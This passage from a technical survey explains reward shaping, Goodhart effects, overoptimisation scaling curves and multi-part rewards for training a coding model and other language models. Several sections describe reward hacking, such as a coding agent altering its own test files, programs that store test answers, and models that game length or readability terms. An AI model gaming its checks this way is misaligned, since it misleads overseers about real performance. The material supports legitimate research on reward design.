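A fixed potential can't reflect what the designers or the learner discover during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change during training, provided that the formula uses each state's potential as it was when the learner arrived there. Suppose B has a potential of 3 when the learner enters it, and the designers then raise the potential to 5. When the learner leaves, the formula must still subtract 3. Subtracting 5 would take away a bonus the learner never received, and the sums would no longer cancel.

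Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated that the potential doesn't even have to converge, using random potentials that kept changing throughout training. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold here, because the starting table is set before the later changes occur. A changing potential can therefore keep affecting how the learner explores, for better or worse, without changing the optimal policies.

### Learners that never reach the optimum

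Large neural networks rarely find an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies alone may be of little use for them. Skalse and colleagues suggest that when an algorithm may miss the optimum, designers may want to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping does this because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's return from a given starting state.

But the ranking of policies doesn't determine which one a learner will have when training ends. Two learners with different potentials can stop at different points, one with a good policy and the other without. A potential that draws a learner towards one region of the problem may leave it with a mediocre policy from that region, even though a better policy exists and still has a higher shaped return. Designers therefore need to test whether a potential helps, using the original reward to measure the result.

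### What this means for the coding model

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) extended the guarantee to problems with several objectives. In these problems, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and there may be no single best policy. Instead, there is a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the true front unchanged, whether one agent is learning or several. Designers could therefore use it to add hints about correctness, speed and documentation without changing the available trade-offs, but they would still have to choose among them.

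To make the coding model's documentation term satisfy the theorem, the designers could use the documentation score of the text so far as a potential. The model earns bonuses as it adds descriptions, but when the program is finished, the potential returns to zero and a final deduction cancels them all. A documented program and an undocumented one that pass the same tests therefore end up with the same total. If the designers leave out the final deduction, the documentation score stays in the total and changes which program is best, so the guarantee no longer applies. A bonus for speed works the same way.

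Partial credit for tests can guide an agent without changing the best behaviour. Suppose an agent repeatedly revises a program that has to pass ten tests. It could gain 0.1 for each additional test that passes, lose 0.1 for each test that an edit breaks, and lose any remaining partial credit when it submits the program. This would leave only the base reward for passing all ten.

As with the boat race, this kind of shaping can't fix a wrong base reward, because it preserves that reward's ranking of policies, including its errors. A program that stores the answers to the tests would still score as well as one that solves the problem.

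### Rewards for the reasoning steps of language models

A language model that reasons at length often receives its only reward at the end, so it is appealing to add hints that reward intermediate steps. But standard GRPO, which gives a whole output a single advantage, would cancel a strictly potential-based hint. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping subtracts the prompt's potential from the total reward of every output in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes this shared change. The hint can only have an effect if the training method gives different steps different credit, and recent methods do this in ways that depart from the theorem.

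Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, divide a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem into segments. At each boundary they make the model stop and answer several times, and they use the share of correct answers as the potential. A segment that makes the problem easier to solve earns a positive bonus. They use the formula of Ng, Harada and Russell but replace the constant γ with a factor that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee in theory, but they do it deliberately because the original reward is the same for a short correct solution as for a rambling one.

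Ai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee instead, that every correct solution has a higher total reward than every incorrect one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. They used a weight of 0.3. The shaping term does change the ranking among correct solutions, favouring shorter ones. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the outputs were 23 to 32 percent shorter. But performance collapsed when they lowered the minimum factor from 0.9 to 0.7. They think the model had begun to cut its reasoning short to avoid the length penalty.

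They also criticise an earlier method, MRT, in which the bonus for a segment is the final outcome minus the potential at the segment's start. They think a model could exploit this by deliberately getting into difficulty and then collecting a large bonus for recovering. Late in MRT training, they found spikes in the share of segments that lowered the potential. The spikes fit their explanation but don't establish it, because unstable training could also have produced them. Also, in the formula they give for MRT, the bonus for recovering goes only to the segment in which the recovery begins, so the earlier segment that caused the difficulty gains nothing from it.

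In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. They ask the model for an answer just before the code runs and again after it has reasoned about the result. An answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. Feng and colleagues argue that the model can't gain reward by writing down its conclusion early, because this would raise both scores equally.

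The opposite trick is harder to rule out. In principle, the model could increase the tool reward by reasoning its way to a wrong answer before the code runs and correcting it afterwards. In the theorem, the first potential in a run can be ignored because the learner has no control over it, but here the model's own reasoning produces the first answer. A full potential-based reward would also penalise the model for reaching the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues' tool reward covers only the change across the tool call, and they switch it off when the call does harm, so the penalty comes only from the reward for the final answer. Their model nevertheless averaged 68.1 percent on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7 percent for the next best agent of its type.

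In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reward the quality of the reasoning itself. They trained a model to judge which of two pieces of reasoning is better organised, sounder and less repetitive, using only pairs in which both reached the correct answer. Adding its scores to the reward in reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9 percent. Because the model was trained on differences between correct solutions, a reward based on its scores can favour one correct solution over another. Unless training subtracts that reward at the end, good reasoning becomes a goal in its own right, as documentation does for the coding model.

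## Why can optimising an imperfect reward harder make results worse?

Potential-based shaping does not correct errors in the base reward, and stronger learners are more likely to find them. Depending on the kind of error, this can merely waste effort or do real damage.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

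The regressional effect comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus random error, whatever scores highest probably scored well partly by luck. A program's measured speed, for example, depends partly on what else the machine was doing during the timing run, so the program with the best time is usually a little slower than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

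An extremal effect occurs when strong selection reaches cases unlike the ones in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Among ordinary programs, the better-commented ones may well be easier to maintain, but we can infer little from that about a program with ten lines of comments per line of code, which hardly anyone would write unless rewarded for it. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some boundary, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to errors of interpolation and extremal effects to errors of extrapolation, which are harder to anticipate.

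A causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Careful programmers tend to describe their functions and check unusual inputs, so documented code may have fewer bugs. Rewarding a model for writing descriptions produces descriptions, but not necessarily those checks. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to change the measurement itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, and a coding agent with access to its test files could similarly alter the tests.

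An adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. In a well-known story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty on cobras, so people began to breed them. A coding model would be an example if it had acquired some aim besides writing good code and passed the tests to pursue that aim. As with the Lego arm, succeeding through a trick does not prove that the model has such an aim. The four effects often occur together.

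### Choosing the best of 1,000 programs

A regressional effect doesn't have to make results worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for one task, and their true quality V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a reviewer could see V and picked the best program, its quality would be 3.24 on average.

Now suppose the reviewer sees only a proxy U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and has the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for the expected quality behind a given score. With both means at zero, it is:

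E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Quality and luck have equal variances, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58. The reviewer therefore gains about 2.3 standard deviations of true quality, instead of the 3.2 that selecting on quality itself would give, and the chosen program's score is on average twice its true quality.

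With a million programs, the expected quality rises to about 3.4. More selection still helps, but quality rises by only a fixed fraction of the increase in the proxy. If the error had four times the variance of quality, the best of 1,000 would gain only 1.45. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true quality would always rise with the proxy. When it falls instead, either the errors are less regular than assumed here or another effect is present.

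*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how results can get worse. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88 in the starting model's outputs, so checking a sample would suggest that the reward is reliable. But the rare bad output has the highest reward. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. As β falls, the good output first replaces the middling one, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. Once β is below about 0.034, the bad output's growing share lowers the average towards 0.4. For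 the coding model, the bad output could be a program that stores the test answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculation for 1,000 programs assumed normal errors, so very large errors were extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether overoptimisation is merely useless (weak Goodhart) or harmful (strong Goodhart).

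A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, is not guaranteed to solve the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

One such policy is almost the same as the original, but raises the probability of outputs that score above some very high t to c/t. Because each of these outputs scores above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t)/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t.

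Suppose p is 1/t³ and the target is a gain of 10. With t = 1,000, the model must produce such outputs 1 percent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it must produce them only once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With normal errors, p shrinks so fast that achieving the same gain with a higher t requires a larger divergence.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model can't be much better than it, however high its reward. Selecting for high scores without a KL penalty can have the same result. Kwa and colleagues consider the case where error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that meet it returns to the original average, because nearly all of them meet it through a huge error. The gain of 2.3 standard deviations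 would then shrink towards zero with more selection. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence, which could allow quality to rise too. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. A model that already has a high reward could make its rare exploits more extreme and stay within the budget by lowering quality somewhat everywhere else. They support this concern with a simplified model, not a proof.

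Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but it was unclear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They then searched for strings with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. More powerful searches might find worse cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also observes that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards.

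The share of tests the coding model passes lies between 0 and 1, so it can't become huge. A speed score equal to the old running time divided by the new one could become huge, because a timing fault might record almost no time for the new run. Capping the score would prevent this. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with a stock-trading agent whose reward should reflect very large losses.

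Independence is a more doubtful assumption than light tails. Adapting an example from Kwa and colleagues, suppose reviewers judge very good and very bad programs exactly but are erratic about those within 1 standard deviation of average, where their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very highest scores then go to middling programs, because a lucky error of 6 is far more common than a quality of 6. As selection gets stronger, the top-scoring program's quality tends to 1 standard deviation above average, rather than to the average as Kwa and colleagues say. Selection still favours the best of the middling programs, but even unlimited selection can't raise quality above that level.

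### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

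In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. The proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If every policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the true ranking of two policies. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns twice as much true reward.

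Even the safe pair becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. This policy earns 1.9 points under the true reward and 0.9 under the proxy. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The same construction works whenever two policies tie under the proxy but not under the true reward. Making the better policy slightly worse can push it just below the other on the proxy while leaving it ahead on the true reward. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that, in finite environments where all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Potential-based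 shaping meets the second condition because it does not change how the true reward ranks policies.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because small random changes to the policy are still possible. But with a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every true reward has at least one useful unhackable proxy, meaning one that neither gives all policies the same value nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

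The theorem doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the reversal is worth only a thousandth of a point. The definition also counts reversals that involve policies training is very unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but training on dishes is very unlikely to produce it.

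*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy counts as hackable only if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the coding model, such a proxy would be hackable only if fully optimising it produced a worse model than the one training started from.

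### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training often helps before it hurts. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. Every reward function gives a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

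Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go any further that way, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can start to lower the true reward. Suppose a coding model divides limited effort between speed, x, and documentation, y, so that x + y can't exceed 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y, so their directions are about 37 degrees apart.

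| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the limit | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the model improves both speed and documentation. Once it reaches the limit, it can raise the proxy only by giving up documentation for speed, and the true reward falls. In larger problems, the path may turn at several faces. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

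To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, tree-shaped problems and random decision processes with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure and measured the true return, which rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases across 30,400 data points.

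The researchers used a standard planning method that computes good policies directly, so the falls are unlikely to come from unstable training. The percentage shows that the effect doesn't require a carefully built example. It is not an estimate of how often real projects fail, because it depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, and designers don't choose rewards at random.

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose designers know that the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's. A step is sure to raise the true reward if the angle between the step and the proxy's direction, plus θ, is less than 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

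(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the two-dimensional example, the proxy's vector has a length of √5, or about 2.24, and the threshold for 37 degrees is 1.34. The model gains 2.24 in proxy reward per unit of distance before it reaches the limit and 0.71 afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops the model at the turn, where the true reward is highest.

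In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the type and size of environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee fails if designers underestimate θ. The rule also needs the coordinates of each policy, which are hard to estimate in large environments such as a language model's, where every possible partial text is a state.

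### Overoptimisation curves for language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth and called its output the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the labels.

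They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy's favourite wins. In reinforcement learning, the proxy supplies the reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β), and it falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd, and it falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

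For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a square root, d, of 2.4. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at about 1,400 answers and disappear at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further from its starting point because each update builds on the last. Without a penalty, its KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

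Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than fitting a formula after seeing all the data. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score, represented by β, mainly to extremal effects. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

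The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt are much less regular. These are some of the answers that one proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
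| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Later work has questioned the explanation for these curves more than their shape. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors should not make results worse. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that answers with unusually large errors tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

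*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) keeps the early rise in proportion to d and the later fall, but makes both depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, so the right KL budget also depends on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how data changed α and β. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimization and related methods, even though these learn from people's choices without training a separate reward model.

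The same survey reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted this. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, dividing training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The 2022 curves all treat a model's score as the truth, so they don't measure any gap between that score and what people want. More recent measurements with rubric rewards are in the discussion of code quality below.

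### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

The average curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments are smooth, but a single agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different measure, and one measured only part of the road. The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy.

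In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, a car had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never reached its destination.

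Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied three other measures of capability, each in one environment. These were training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. Increasing any of the three could lower the true reward. The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases they correlated positively with the true reward, even in trained agents that were exploiting them. The exception was the highway proxy that rewarded average speed.

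Two of the five failures depend heavily on what counts as the true objective. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see an outbreak. In the glucose simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. Someone with different priorities could consider either change an improvement.

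Gao and colleagues found less reason for concern about larger models. Their 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. They tested only two sizes, and they compared scores at equal KL divergence. Pan and colleagues did not hold that divergence fixed when they compared trained agents, so a larger network could learn a completely different strategy.

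An abrupt change is hard to predict from earlier results, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested three detectors on five traffic and COVID tasks, scoring them on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. The highest score was 89 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

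## Why is a reward with several parts harder to get right?

A composite reward can fail even if every measure in it is accurate, because its weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

### A weighted sum and a gate

Suppose the designers of the coding model give tests a weight of 0.5, and speed and documentation 0.25 each. One program passes all its tests but is slow and has few comments. Another fails most of its tests but is fast and thoroughly documented.

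| Program | Tests | Speed | Documentation | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Faulty | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct, with padded comments | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The faulty program gets the higher weighted sum. It may even be faster because of the fault, since a program that skips the difficult cases has less work to do.

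The designers could increase the weight on tests. If speed and documentation share the rest equally, the correct program wins once the weight on tests is above 0.56. But a program that passes nine tests in ten, with full marks for everything else, would still beat it until that weight reached 0.88. If the program passed 99 tests in 100, the weight would have to reach about 0.99, which leaves almost nothing for speed and documentation.

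With a gate, a program earns credit for speed and documentation only if it passes every test, so the faulty program's score drops to 0.20. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, also advise against sums that let other scores make up for failed tests. But the gate doesn't separate useful comments from padding. Comments that only restate each line can raise the correct program's score from 0.625 to 0.825. A program that stores the test answers also passes the gate.

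Plain weighted sums can still produce better models. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) added scores for syntax, style and security warnings, unit tests, and similarity to a reference program's data flow, along with a KL term. Their small model's success rate on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, rose from 46.0 to 65.3 percent. They compared the model only before and after training, so the result doesn't show which terms helped or whether a gate would have done better.

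### Groups with no correct program

When every program in a group fails, GRPO can learn only from the secondary scores, and giving them a small weight doesn't help. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a hard problem and all of them fail every test. Four have full documentation, four have none, and their speed scores are equal. The rewards are 0.25 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the documented programs have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If the designers cut the weight on documentation to 0.01, the rewards and their standard deviation shrink together, and the advantages are still 1 and −1. For a secondary score s with weight w:

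A = (ws − mean of ws) / (standard deviation of ws) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The weight cancels.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the effect on language models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a small reward for accurately predicting what they would observe next. The prediction rewards could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, but every ALFWorld run that combined them with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. The agents settled into predictable routines, so their predictions became almost perfect but their success rate fell to about zero. Cutting the prediction reward's weight to a tenth of its original value changed neither the size of the advantages nor the result.

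When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary training without the prediction reward. The same change without the prediction reward gave 52.6 percent, so the prediction reward had contributed nothing. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse, but success reached only 39.6 percent. Many of these comparisons used a single training run, and all the runs were short. The collapse is better established, because it recurred with three model sizes and several group sizes.

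With a gate on the coding model's reward, speed and documentation don't affect the rewards in groups with no correct program. Failed programs can still receive different rewards based on the share of tests they pass, and Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this too in *CoRPO*. If four programs pass 40, 20, 10 and 10 percent of their tests, the average is 20 percent, so GRPO reinforces the 40 percent program even though it is wrong. Their method compares each output with the group average or a minimum standard for correctness, whichever is higher, so a failed output never has a positive advantage.

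This is a drawback if the designers use partial credit to guide training towards full solutions. The method also needs a reward that separates correct programs from faulty ones. With the gate, every correct program scores at least 0.5 and every faulty one scores less, so 0.5 would work as the standard. With the plain sum, no standard would work, because the faulty program scores 0.70 and the correct one 0.625.

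The cancelled weight can be useful when the outputs are already correct. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition mathematics problems without giving it the answers. They rewarded each output for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. Outputs that agreed could also earn or lose up to 0.05 depending on how the model's uncertainty varied during its reasoning. When every output agreed, this small term determined the whole update. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher with the term than without it.

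Gwak and Ritter consider another of their results stronger. They trained on a fixed set of answers they had checked, giving more weight to correct answers whose reasoning scored well on the same measure. This raised accuracy by 1.93 points over equal weighting, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.44 to 3.44. Both experiments applied the secondary preference only to answers that had met the main requirement, or appeared to, whereas Wang's agents could earn the prediction reward even when they failed.

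### Normalising each reward separately

Even when some programs pass, the term with the largest weight may not have the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. Suppose that on an easy problem the share of tests passed has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the documentation score has one of 0.4. After applying weights of 0.5 and 0.25, these become 0.025 and 0.1. Ignoring speed, the advantage has a correlation of 0.24 with tests and 0.97 with documentation, even though tests have twice the weight.

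Ichihara and colleagues found this imbalance when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one prompt with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A language model used as a judge rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

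The remedy is to normalise each reward within the group before adding them, which gives every reward the same influence if the rewards are uncorrelated. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8 percent of the time. The accuracy measure was also flawed, because it gave the English sentence 0.57 and a real Japanese translation only 0.69. Normalising the rewards separately stopped readability from dominating but did not fix the accuracy measure.

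In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately, then normalise the combined advantages again across the whole training batch. Suppose a group has two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one output fails both. GRPO gives the other output the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage is 0.71 if it earns one and 1.41 if it earns both.

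Normalising each reward separately can't break every tie. Liu and colleagues describe three outputs, where the first two earn only one reward, the same one, and the third earns only the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero for each output, although Liu and colleagues say that separate normalisation would give these outputs non-zero advantages.

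Liu and colleagues first trained a model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. Unlike Wang, they found that simply removing the division by the standard deviation did harm, because the model never learned the format. This was probably because their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and their format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated without a correction for scale.

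They also trained a model on programming problems, which are closer to the running example. One version had two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for keeping the response short, which the model could earn only if it passed every test. Another version added a reward for code that ran without errors. Each cell gives the percentage of tests passed, then the percentage of programs with errors.

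| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1 / 32.9 | 67.2 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 47.3 / 29.7 | 63.2 / 14.1 | 65.8 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 46.5 / 27.8 | 68.1 / 7.0 | 71.2 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 1.8 |
| Taco | 28.1 / 48.9 | 45.1 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 28.0 |

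With two rewards, the share of tests passed was 1 to 3 percentage points higher under GDPO than under GRPO. With three, the shares were about the same, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. The third reward had no gate, so a program could earn it by running without errors even if its answer was wrong. These differences are small, and unlike the tool-calling results, they are not averages over several training runs.

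Liu and colleagues also found that weights were a poor way to set priorities when one goal was much easier than another. In a mathematics experiment, reducing the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, and with GDPO it raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent.

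Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every program in a group has a documentation score of 0.80 or 0.81, the method stretches that gap to the same size as one between 0 and 1. Wang tried a form of separate normalisation and found that it prevented collapse but gave lower success than training without the extra reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, describes four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness. It attributes this to the extra terms diluting the signal from correctness, but one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the attempts were not clean tests.

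*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalisation further to correct for correlations between rewards. It can work with GDPO but does not always improve on it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is a hidden form of weighting because it adds the normalised rewards together before each update, so conflicting goals can still interfere with one another.

### What no choice of weights can do

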